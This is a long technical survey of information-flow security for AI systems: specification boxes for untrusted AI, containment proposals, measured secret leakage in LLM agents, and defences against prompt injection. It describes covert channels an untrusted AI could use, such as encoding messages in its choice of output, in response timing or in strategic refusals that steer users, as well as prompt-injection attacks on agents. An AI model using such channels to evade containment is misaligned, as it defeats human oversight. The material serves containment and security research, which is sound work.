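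Refinement preserves every trace property because it never adds a trace. But Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes that removing traces from a set can violate some hyperproperties, so a secure system can have an insecure refinement.

Morgan (2006) gives a very short example, with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h of the same type T:

`specification:   choose v from T`
`implementation:  v := h`

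Under the specification, v may take any value whatever h is, so an observer learns nothing about h. The implementation is a valid refinement because h is one of the values in T, but it reveals h completely. If the secret is one bit, the specification permits all four pairs of h and v. The implementation keeps only the two where v equals h, which are exactly the traces of circuit B, the one that copied the key to its output.

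The strict two-run definition of noninterference doesn't have this defect, because if every pair of runs in a set agrees, so does every pair in a smaller set. But a specification that leaves v open fails the strict definition, because two of its runs can differ in v even when their public inputs are the same. A specification that leaves such details open needs a looser definition, such as one that requires the same set of outputs to be possible for every secret. An implementer can break that requirement by removing some of the possible outputs.

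An implementer's job is to remove possibilities. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes an implementation as the choice of a scheduler that settles everything the specification left open. In a specification interface, the AI is that scheduler. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) describes how an insider can use such freedom to send information to an outsider in an agreed code. The schedule of ten tasks is such a code.

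The freedom can be hard to notice, because a specification often treats different outputs as the same. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) attributes many of its "devious refinements" to cases where several concrete representations stand for one abstract value. For example, a set of ten tasks has no order, but the list that stores it does. The paper also suggests that "paradox", the usual name for the problem, may overstate it. Refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, and nobody should expect it to preserve properties of the specification itself.

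Researchers have proposed stricter kinds of refinement. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), an implementation counts as a security-preserving refinement only if it keeps the unwinding conditions that the specification satisfied, which are conditions on individual steps that together imply noninterference. A specification can also require a random choice instead of leaving the choice to the implementer. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) explains that an implementer can't refine a probabilistic choice away. If the specification requires v to be 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever h is, the program `v := h` no longer meets it.

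Either repair can stop a program from leaking the data it processes. A user who wants a password manager from an AI should ask for a proof that the program doesn't leak its data. But neither repair stops the AI from using its choice of program to convey what it knew when it wrote the program. The variable names in a password manager that satisfies noninterference can still spell out a message. Ruling this out with noninterference would require proving noninterference for the AI itself, and specification interfaces exist because people can't prove such things about an AI.

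### Leaving the AI no choice

The alternative is to reduce N to 1. For the schedule, the specification could require alphabetical order. Or a few lines of trusted code in the box could sort or shuffle the list after the AI has finished, so that the order the AI chose never leaves the box.

Programs are harder because a trusted formatter can delete comments and rename variables, but it can't remove the choice between two sorting algorithms. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay on using an untrusted AI for mathematically defined problems, suggests a rule that works for any kind of solution, which is to return the shortest one and break ties by alphabetical order. Only one answer satisfies this rule, but the AI has to prove that no shorter solution exists and that none of the same length comes earlier alphabetically. For programs in general, no algorithm can always find the shortest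 one, and even with limits on running time and memory the search may take far too long.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* had suggested a way to get a unique answer one bit at a time. The AI gives its solution to a filter, which tells the user only whether the solution was valid. The user first asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, until the filter reports success. The user then asks for a proof of that length that starts with 0, tries 1 if that fails, and finds each remaining bit the same way. This takes about two questions per bit. A faster version needs around 80 questions for a proof with a trillion bits.

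The filter can confirm a "yes", which requires an actual solution, but not a "no", since the AI may have found a solution and withheld it. The essay relied on rewards and punishments to prevent this, with a new AI for each question. Commenters objected that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, and a later note in the essay concedes that the scheme doesn't work.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* replaces the incentives with interactive proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges many messages with a simple verifier, which sends questions based on random numbers that the prover can't see. A well-known theorem shows that the verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it would take an extremely long time. The probability of error can be made as small as desired. The answers that can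 be checked this way include "no such solution exists". Only the verdict leaves the box, so apart from rare errors, the AI can only give the correct answer or none.

### Timing, quotas and refusals

Suppose that an observer can distinguish T different moments at which the answer might arrive, and that the AI can also refuse. The limit for one question becomes:

`bits per question ≤ log₂(N · T + 1)`

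For the ten tasks, if the reply can come at any second of one minute, this is about 27.7 bits. Both essays recommend a fixed response time. In the older one, the filter accepts solutions only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. A late answer counts as a refusal. This is Lampson's masking rule, which the box enforces, and it reduces T to 1.

With one permitted output and a fixed response time, N and T are both 1, and the limit is log₂ 2, or one bit. That bit is the choice between answering and refusing. It can't be removed, because a box must be able to return nothing when the AI can't solve the problem. Lampson's service could also reject a job. An AI that pretends to fail on some of 100 questions can send up to 100 bits. If the user stops for good after the first refusal, only 101 outcomes are possible and the total falls to about 6.7 bits, but an honest failure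 would also end the work.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* treats refusals as a potentially fatal obstacle. People who get no answer ask a different question next, so the AI could withhold answers to steer them towards a plan of its own, without outputting any code. The essay suggests fixing the whole sequence of questions in advance, including what to ask after each refusal. It notes that this may be a severe handicap, because the users would need a complete strategy before they know any of the answers.

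A quota on answers is easier to enforce, and corresponds to Lampson's alternative of limiting a channel's capacity. However, a limit below the size of a secret doesn't protect it. Five schedules can carry about 109 bits of a 128-bit key, which leaves an attacker about 540,000 keys to try, and a computer can try them all in less than a second. The number of bits also doesn't measure how important a message is, since one bit can reveal whether a company is about to go bankrupt.

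### Keeping facts away from the AI

All these measures limit what an AI can convey. *Side-channels*, a short essay on AI containment, argues that it is easier to limit what the AI can find out. The usual warning that side channels are inevitable is about information leaving a computer. Someone outside can measure any physical effect, such as sound, heat, magnetic fields or precise timing, but an attacker inside a computation can't open the case or attach a probe. If the computer evaluates a deterministic function correctly, the result depends only on the inputs, so the attacker can learn only what those inputs reveal.

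According to the essay, an AI with a specific task could therefore remain ignorant of, say, human psychology or virology, under two conditions:

- Its training inputs would have been just as likely in a universe with different biology and chemistry. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition, and so might simulations of randomly shaped objects under Newton's laws.
- It runs in a fully deterministic sandbox, with no clock, network or source of randomness, and with error-correcting memory.

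In hardware verification terms, this is a noninterference requirement with the outside world as the source and the AI as the sink. If it holds, the AI can still choose any of the 3,628,800 schedules, but it has no facts about virology to encode in that choice.

Commenters challenged the second condition, pointing out that rounding errors in long sums can reveal how many processor cores shared the work, and that Spectre lets code inside a sandbox read data outside it. The essay replies that Spectre needs a source of timing, which a deterministic sandbox doesn't provide. One commenter answered that the code might build a crude clock from a hardware fault, for example by counting how many operations it takes to flip a bit in a neighbouring memory cell. Random memory errors seem a smaller worry. The essay cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3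 took 1 to 3 million device-hours, which gives an average of at most 0.06 faults for the whole training run. Blockchain programs already run deterministically, but making AI training on graphics processors deterministic would take more work.

The first condition is the more restrictive one. The essay notes that large collections of web text don't meet it. An AI that learned to program from such text has also read about psychology, virology and computer security, so the argument doesn't apply to the language models that currently write programs and proofs. Each specification is also an input, and an AI asked for a program that schedules hospital staff learns that hospitals exist and how they work. The argument is strongest for narrow systems that learn from games or simulations, but most of the software people would want from a box requires a general-purpose programmer.

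### A unique answer that is still dangerous

An AI that has no choice over its answer can't hide a message in it, but the answer itself may still be harmful. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* acknowledges this with an extreme example. If almost every cure for cancer also killed people, a procedure that removed the AI's influence over the choice of cure would probably still return a deadly one.

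A real case needs only one line of specification:

`given n > 1, return the prime factors of n in increasing order`

Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one such list, so N is 1. The proof is easy to check, because the checker only has to multiply the factors and confirm that each is prime. The output depends on n alone, so it satisfies noninterference for any secret the AI holds. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* includes breaking cryptographic systems among the tasks its set-up could clearly perform. If n comes from someone's public RSA key, anyone who reads the list can compute the private key and decrypt that person's messages.

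## A language model agent that holds a secret

A language model agent is software that lets a language model act through tools, for example by reading a user's email or sending a message. It often needs private data such as passwords, health records or calendar entries. This is the AI case closest to a chip. The source is the secret, a known piece of text in the model's input, and the sinks are the messages and tool calls that outsiders can see. An engineer can therefore state the claim to check, as Subramanyan and Arora could for Intel's CKey. But nobody has a usable description of what happens between the source and the sinks.

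### Noninterference for a system that samples its answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs with the same input can give different answers. The strict two-run definition would therefore reject the model even if it held no secret. The requirement has to apply to the distribution of outputs instead. Probabilistic noninterference requires that changing the secret never changes the probability of any output.

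Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, state this requirement for agents, with a tolerance δ. In simplified form it reads:

`for every context c and all secrets s, s′:`
`distance( outputs(c, s), outputs(c, s′) ) ≤ δ`

Here `outputs(c, s)` is the distribution of everything the agent sends out when its context c contains the secret s. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of outputs. If δ is 0, the distributions must be identical. The comparison uses the raw output, so it also covers a secret that the agent encodes, paraphrases or splits into pieces, and the specification doesn't have to list the ways a secret could be hidden.

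Suppose an agent holds a secret bit and someone asks it to toss a coin. It answers "heads" 50% of the time if the bit is 0 and 60% of the time if the bit is 1, so the distance is 0.1. If both bits are equally likely, an attacker who sees one answer can guess the bit correctly 55% of the time. With about 270 answers, the success rate rises to 95%.

The agent can give either answer whichever bit it holds, so no pair of runs proves the leak. A single pair of runs can refute noninterference for a deterministic circuit, but an agent's answers follow a distribution, and Li and colleagues point out that a finite sample is never conclusive evidence about a distribution. Self-composition doesn't solve the problem, because it needs an adequate model of what both copies would do. Li and colleagues use the definition as a standard for their own system but don't claim to meet it.

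### Measuring what models leak

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested whether the outputs of eight proprietary models depend on a secret. They put a random number in each model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. No model revealed the number in 160 direct requests for it.

They then sent the models ordinary requests that didn't mention the secret, and trained a small language model, the decoder, to guess the number from the replies. They had planted the secrets, so they knew the correct number for each training example. They drew 1,000 random numbers for each model and length of secret, and tested the decoder on the tenth of the data they had held back from training.

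| Digits in the secret | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every secret, for six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 | every secret, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 | 82% of secrets for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 | 41% of individual digits, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

These are the best results over all the requests and decoders that the researchers tried. Selecting the best exaggerates results near chance, but it can't explain an 82% success rate when a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries. The two-digit result is less impressive, because there are only 100 two-digit numbers and the decoder's training data probably included all of them. Most of the four-digit secrets must have been new to it. The 82% also depended on adapting later requests to the digits already recovered. With fixed requests, the success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was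 44%.

Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked some information about one- and two-digit secrets but stayed at chance for secrets of four or more digits. That doesn't quite fit another result in the same study. For eight-digit secrets, the decoder found the first digit more than 30% of the time for seven of the eight models, so at least one of these two must have leaked a little.

Fairoze and colleagues suspect that the instruction to protect the number causes the leak. A model that avoids writing one particular number makes all the others slightly more likely, so its answers depend on the number it avoids. Several findings support this explanation:

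- When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected one.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5.4% of digits right when the instruction was terse, which is no better than chance, and 64.3% when it was long and emphatic.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number however the researchers worded the instruction, and it leaked under every wording.

Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked more, but this correlation comes mostly from the gap between the models that leak and those that hardly do.

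Probabilistic noninterference would require a model to write any given number equally often whether or not that number is the secret. Existing privacy benchmarks instead have a judge read each answer and look for the secret, whether word for word, paraphrased or implied. Because the judge examines one trace at a time, it would flag the secret number when it appeared by chance and miss the pattern across many answers.

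The attacker must know which model the agent uses, be able to query that model freely, and know the length of the secret. The agent's instructions must also single out the value to protect, since a general request for discretion gave the decoder no usable signal. Most of the leakage came from requests for numbers, while open-ended requests and longer conversations leaked almost nothing. The study tested only secrets made of random digits, not passwords or other free text. The results therefore show that these models violate noninterference, but not that an attacker could recover whatever secret an agent holds.

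A second experiment tested only whether a given stored fact about a user, such as a health condition, was in the context of Claude Opus 4.6. With false alarms limited to 2.4%, a trained classifier detected 14.0% of the facts that were present. A language model that read the text for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. The gain is modest and was measured on a single user's profile.

Better training may not remove the leak. In OLMo-3-32B-Think, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits in the base model to 1.37 bits in the finished one, so the finished model leaked more. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train a model to treat all possible secrets alike when those secrets form a small, known set. But for secrets in ordinary language, nobody knows the full set of texts the model would have to treat alike.

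### Labelling the data around the model

An engineer who can't prove that a model keeps secrets can treat the model as untrusted and control the data that enters and leaves it. Ordinary software attaches a label to each piece of data, like a taint bit, and checks the labels before every tool call. Researchers developed this approach mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them. The labels therefore record who may read the data (confidentiality) and whether an outsider could have written it (integrity).

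*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a list of permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. FIDES labels a model's answer by combining the labels of everything the model received, much like the crude taint rule for a gate. A precise rule would need something like a truth table, which nobody has for a language model.

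Under the crude rule, one untrusted email taints the whole conversation, and the agent can then do very little. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern avoids this by using two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and only a quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted data.

CaMeL extends this pattern. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels and checking policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe this design in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, and they found two ways information escapes the tracking.

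The first leak is Denning's implicit flow. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. If a program changes a public variable only when an account balance is low, a run with a high balance skips the change, and the variable stays public although its value reveals that the balance is high. Gate-level tracking catches such flows, but an interpreter can miss them because it never executes the assignment it skips. The second leak comes from the ordinary Python loop that restarts CaMeL's interpreter after an error. A secret can determine whether a policy blocks a run, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. The loop doesn't track labels or limit the number of attempts, so an attacker could obtain a whole secret one bit at a time.

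Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. They don't aim for noninterference because, they argue, it would in effect forbid every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. Under explicit secrecy, the agent's choice of which sequence of steps to take may depend on secrets, but for any given sequence, the values it writes to public places must not. An agent that sends the word "hello" to Bob if a diagnosis is positive, and to Carol if it is negative, satisfies explicit secrecy, even though anyone who sees which of them received the message learns the diagnosis.

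### One email, step by step

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and, if one requests a meeting, to add the meeting to the calendar. An outsider could have written the emails, so their text is untrusted. FIDES keeps that text in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names.

| Step | What the planning model sees | Integrity of the new data |
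|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | the whole request | trusted |
| A tool fetches the emails | the name of variable 1 | untrusted |
| The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request | the name of variable 2 | untrusted, but only yes or no |
| The planning model opens variable 2 | "yes" | untrusted, but only yes or no |
| The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants | the name of variable 3 | untrusted |
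| The planning model calls the calendar tool with variable 3 | the result of the call | checked against the policy before the call |

A strict policy would allow a tool call only if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision to make it. This plan breaks that policy when the planning model opens variable 2. FIDES therefore includes the data's type in its label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text, because a single bit is very unlikely to carry a working prompt injection.

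Accepting the answer is an endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification. FIDES can use the same method to declassify. If the emails are confidential, a policy may let a yes-or-no answer about them go to someone who isn't allowed to read them. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but the bits add up if the agent asks more questions.

The labels also don't guarantee that the calendar entry is correct. An attacker can't use the email to make the agent call a different tool, but can still mislead the quarantined model about the date. Costa and colleagues note that in a similar task, which asks for a summary, an email could trick the quarantined model into returning an empty one. A stricter policy could also require the tool call's arguments to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't take the meeting details from the email.

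### A machine-checked guarantee

Garby and colleagues developed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, that closes both gaps they found in CaMeL. Every value has a label, and so does every conversation with the model, because a model that has received a secret may repeat it later. A program can clear a conversation, or ask a question in a temporary copy and discard it afterward. If the model returns code, the code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. The interpreter also stops any run in which a secret would determine whether a public conversation changes, which prevents the leak through a skipped assignment.

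Using the proof assistant Lean, they proved that every program in this language satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model and holds even for agents that generate and run their own code. It assumes that each of the model's answers depends only on the current conversation and chance. A provider that secretly carried memories from one conversation to another would break that assumption.

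The guarantee has one built-in exception, which is that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. This includes runs that the interpreter stops for breaking a policy. Garby and colleagues had to find a definition that allows this and nothing else. Theirs accepts two output distributions if a third one, with probabilities that add up to at most 1, is at least as large as both for every output. Suppose that a program behaves like this:

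| Secret | Outputs "yes" | Outputs "no" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A distribution with 0.5 for each answer is at least as large as both rows, so the program passes. If secret 1 gave "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with 0.4, the third distribution would have to assign at least 0.6 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no". These add up to 1.1, which is more than 1, so the program would fail. Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between the two output distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.25 in the table, so the distributions must be identical if a program always finishes.

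None of this shows that the model itself keeps secrets. The interpreter treats everything the model writes after receiving a secret as secret. In the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, the model held a number and answered requests in the same conversation. An LLMbda program would label all those answers secret, and a tool that checks labels would not send them to an outsider. To answer outsiders, the program would have to use a conversation that had never contained the number.

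Exceptions are still necessary, and the language requires the programmer to write them out. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program must apply the `endorse` instruction to the category before the email tool accepts it. A reviewer can search for that word, but in a system that relaxes its tracking silently, an intended exception can be hard to tell from a leak. With n categories, an attacker who writes the email can influence at most log₂ n bits of the subject. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the guarantee for secrets.

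### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for agents, and it includes prompt injections meant to divert them. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running on GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
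|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded, but none did with the checks, after the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. FIDES completed only about half the tasks on average, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so a current model might lose less. The evaluation left out the typed yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show how many tasks that exception would recover.

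Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in their own language and tested it on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of them. In their tests, CaMeL completed 66.7% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. Across the three models they used for Randori, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

These results are encouraging, but the banking set has only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are roughly 20 points or more. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it lets the model write endorsements into its own program, although before the model has seen any outside data. When the researchers withdrew that permission, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

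### Relative security

A declassification policy has to state what each task may release, and someone has to write it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids this by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak:

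`for any two runs of the agent that let the attacker tell s from s′,`
`two runs of the reference agent also let the attacker tell s from s′`

Researchers first developed relative security for speculative execution. The reference is the same program running without speculation, and the program is secure if speculation adds no leak. A leakage contract has to list what a processor may reveal, but under relative security a system may reveal whatever the reference reveals.

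Dongol illustrates the idea with an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. This violates noninterference because the reply depends on private data. It still satisfies relative security, since the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine request. If the email also asks for a password reset code and the assistant includes it, the assistant violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

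Dongol also proves that an agent is relatively secure if its monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It applies to an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. An attacker who can also time the messages may learn more. In one example, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction tries to send private data. The monitor allows the send only if the data equals the approved text, in which case the reply leaves one step early. The message is the same either way, but its timing reveals whether the data matches the approved text.

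The definition can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent lets anyone guess a password and replies only whether the guess is right. For any two passwords, some guess tells them apart. If an injected instruction makes the real agent send the whole password, it therefore distinguishes no passwords that guessing could not, and the agent counts as relatively secure. Dongol gives a stricter version that excludes this case by not letting the reference agent's input depend on the secret.

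Relative security also wouldn't rule out the leakage that Fairoze and colleagues measured, because it treats the model's ordinary work as part of the plan, which both agents share. If a model avoids a protected number in its normal answers, the reference agent avoids it too. Dongol's framework doesn't cover probabilistic guarantees or agents whose model chooses every step itself, and many current agents work that way.

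### Permitted steps that leak together

All these systems approve an agent's actions one at a time, but approved actions can still combine to produce a forbidden result. Computer scientists have long known that connecting secure components can create an insecure system. Daryl McCullough showed in 1988 that two systems can each satisfy a form of noninterference while the system made by connecting them does not.

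Probabilistic noninterference has the same weakness. Suppose that two components share a fair coin toss r, and that the second one also holds a secret bit s:

`component 1 outputs:  r`
`component 2 outputs:  s ⊕ r`

Each output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever s is, so each component passes. But an observer who sees both outputs can XOR them to get s.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study this problem in agents whose guard checks each tool call separately. Some failures occur within a single run, as when a user agrees to share a limited amount of information and the agent exceeds the limit over several messages that are each acceptable on their own. A guard can prevent this by keeping a record of earlier steps. In one test, an agent broke a consent rule in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that checked the steps together prevented every violation.

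Other failures don't appear in any single run. In their main example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when the user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose that Monday and Thursday are free. The assistant offers Monday if the appointment on Tuesday is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but someone who knows the pattern learns about the interview. The rule that the assistant breaks is a version of noninterference with declassification:

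`if two runs have the same public inputs and the same free slots,`
`they must disclose the same thing`

Any single run satisfies this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a guard that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation. For the same reason, no exact test for leaks in a circuit can work on single traces. A more capable guard doesn't help. When the researchers showed nine language models a violation of this kind one action at a time, the models almost always approved it, but they flagged it when shown both runs together. None of the six commercial and research guardrails in the survey compares runs.

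Random choices complicate the comparison. An assistant that picks a free day by tossing a coin can also make different offers in two runs without revealing anything. The rule then has to require that the probability of each offer not depend on the hidden reason, and comparing runs gives only statistical evidence of whether the assistant complies. Someone also has to decide which information the user's request covers and which differences between two offers count as a disclosure. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of human judgement.

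A cautious guard could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons for the appointments, but then the assistant couldn't offer any times. Pandey and colleagues also mention an older technique that runs a separate copy of a program for each security level. The copy that writes to outsiders would receive a calendar showing only free and busy times, so the interview couldn't influence its offers.

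## Specifying that an answer enables no harm

An assistant that sees only free and busy times can't reveal why its user is busy, because it never receives the reason. Engineers can't keep dangerous knowledge from a model in the same way, because that knowledge may not be in any single input. The model can derive it from public facts, just as a computer can derive the secret prime factors behind someone's RSA key from a public number.

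Whether those factors do any harm depends on who receives them. The key's owner already knows them, and a person who never comes across anything encrypted or signed with the key can't use them. Someone who has intercepted the owner's messages can read them all. To say that an answer enables harm is therefore to compare what a recipient can do with the answer and without it. Written side by side, the two claims are:

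`no leak:  for all secrets s, s′:  output(public, s) = output(public, s′)`
`no harm:  for every recipient r:  harm(r, with answer) ≤ harm(r, without answer)`

The first line, noninterference, compares two runs of one machine, and an engineer can build two copies of the machine and give them the same public inputs. The second line compares two courses of events outside the machine, only one of which will happen. It also needs a description of r that covers what the recipient knows, owns and has learned from other answers.

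Neither claim implies the other. The list of factors leaks no secret that the AI holds, but it enables some recipients to do harm. An agent that reveals its user's favourite colour violates noninterference but probably harms nobody. Moon and Varshney left deception and manipulation out of containment verification because both depend on what words mean, and specifying that an answer enables no harm involves the same difficulty.

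### Judging an output by its meaning

The simplest approach ignores the recipient and sorts outputs into permitted and forbidden. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define such a filter, which passes every text in a set P unchanged and replaces any other text with one from P, such as a refusal. They call the filter syntactic if P depends only on the form of a text, as with a list of banned words, and semantic if P depends on its meaning.

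Many outputs are programs, and the meaning of a program is what it does. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what a filter can find out about that:

`{ M : L(M) ∈ B } is undecidable, unless B contains every behaviour or none`

Here M is a program, L(M) is the set of inputs it accepts, and B is the set of permitted behaviours. No algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour is permitted.

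Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They cite malware detection as evidence that the task is still hard in practice. The theorem also assumes that the filter must classify every program correctly, so it doesn't apply to a filter that may reject harmless programs. A proof checker is such a filter, because it rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to a specification interface, although someone still has to write down B.

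Their second theorem concerns texts of limited length, so memory plays no part in it. It needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting to its output if the user asks for it.
- A rewritten text is as forbidden as the original if the recipient can reverse the rewriting.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which rewritings the recipient can reverse.

Under these assumptions, a semantic filter must permit either every text or none. Suppose it permits one text and forbids another. Some reversible rewriting turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter can't rule out that the model used this rewriting and that the recipient can reverse it, so it would have to forbid the permitted text too, which is a contradiction.

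The proof is correct, but its conclusion rests almost entirely on the last two assumptions. Together they make the meaning of a text depend on what the recipient knows and set no limit on what that can be. By that standard, "good morning" is a forbidden text, since two people could have agreed that it stands for one. The first assumption was doubtful in 2023 because, as Glukhov and colleagues noted, models often made mistakes in such tasks. It is more plausible now because many models can run code.

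The theorem doesn't cover filters that also examine the user's question or the model's internal state. Glukhov and colleagues expect those filters to face other difficulties, including the one from Rice's theorem. They also describe a very strict syntactic filter that permits only inputs and outputs from a preapproved list. It can give a guarantee if someone checks every combination of entries, but the model then works like a large lookup table.

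Both theorems cover whether an output could carry forbidden content, but not how much the recipient learns from it. Glukhov and colleagues mention a case where this difference matters. A model that outputs single letters supplies the parts of every forbidden text, but a person who knows how to order them already knows the text.

### Measuring what the recipient learns

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) includes the recipient's knowledge in the definition and distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a text from a forbidden set, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a harmful question and will use any output that makes the right answer seem more likely. A model that never produces a forbidden text can still help an inferential adversary.

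For a harmful question with one dangerous answer, they define impermissible information leakage from the recipient's belief in that answer before and after the exchange:

`leakage = p_after · log₂(p_after / p_before)`

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown, in bits. On its own, it gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both multiply the belief by nine. But after the second rise, the recipient still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by the factor in front corrects for this, giving 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 for the second.

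Suppose a recipient is choosing between two candidate answers, a dangerous one (A) and a harmless one (B), which at first seem equally likely. A model's reply names the true answer 90% of the time. The table shows the leakage for each possible reply, first counting only the dangerous answer, then both.

| Reply | Belief in A afterwards | Leakage, counting A only | Total, counting A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
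| "A" | 0.9 | 0.76 bits | 0.53 bits |
| "B" | 0.1 | −0.23 bits | 0.53 bits |
| a refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The model outputs "A" and "B" equally often, so the expected leakage of one reply is the average of 0.76 and −0.23, or about 0.27 bits. The average of the last column, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Glukhov and colleagues reject it because it treats a reply of "B" as being as bad as "A". A provider who wants to prevent harm has no reason to object when a recipient becomes confident of the harmless answer.

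Under this choice, the measure records no leakage if the true answer is A and the model convinces the recipient of B, so a filter can score well by allowing false answers. To require honest answers as well, a specification would need a separate condition.

### A bound over several answers

In the same paper, a censorship mechanism is a random procedure that takes a question and the model's possible answers and decides what the user receives. It is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if it meets this condition for a given harmful question:

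`for every prior belief in Φ and every choice of k questions:`
`expected leakage over all k replies ≤ ε`

Φ is the set of beliefs that recipients might start with. The condition covers k questions because replies that each reveal little can reveal a lot together.

Checking every combination of k questions soon becomes impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound for mechanisms that satisfy the condition for single questions:

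`leakage over k replies ≤ k · ε + dependence between the replies`

The second term is zero if the replies are deterministic or independent once the true answer is fixed. In the example, asking the same question twice with independent errors leaks about 0.37 bits, below the bound of 0.53. When replies depend on each other, the second term can account for the whole leak, as with the two components that shared a coin toss and revealed a secret bit only when combined.

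The definition covers k questions chosen in advance, but a real user can choose each question after reading the previous reply. Fairoze and colleagues, whose paper was discussed earlier, set up a general game for adversaries who adapt like this. The adversary reads a model's harmless replies and has to decide whether some statement about the model's hidden context is true. The game measures secrecy, because its target is a designated input. The adversary sees only the model's text, so the measured leakage is a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internals could extract. A guarantee needs an upper bound that holds for every adversary, which experiments can't supply.

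To apply the 2024 definition, a provider would need a list of harmful questions, the dangerous answers to each, and the prior beliefs of everyone who might ask. Glukhov and colleagues could measure beliefs in their experiments because the recipient was a language model answering multiple-choice questions, and they could read the probability it gave to each option, but nobody can do that for the public. The measure also covers only belief, so a recipient who learns a dangerous fact but lacks the equipment to use it gets the same score as one who has the equipment ready.

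### The cost in usefulness

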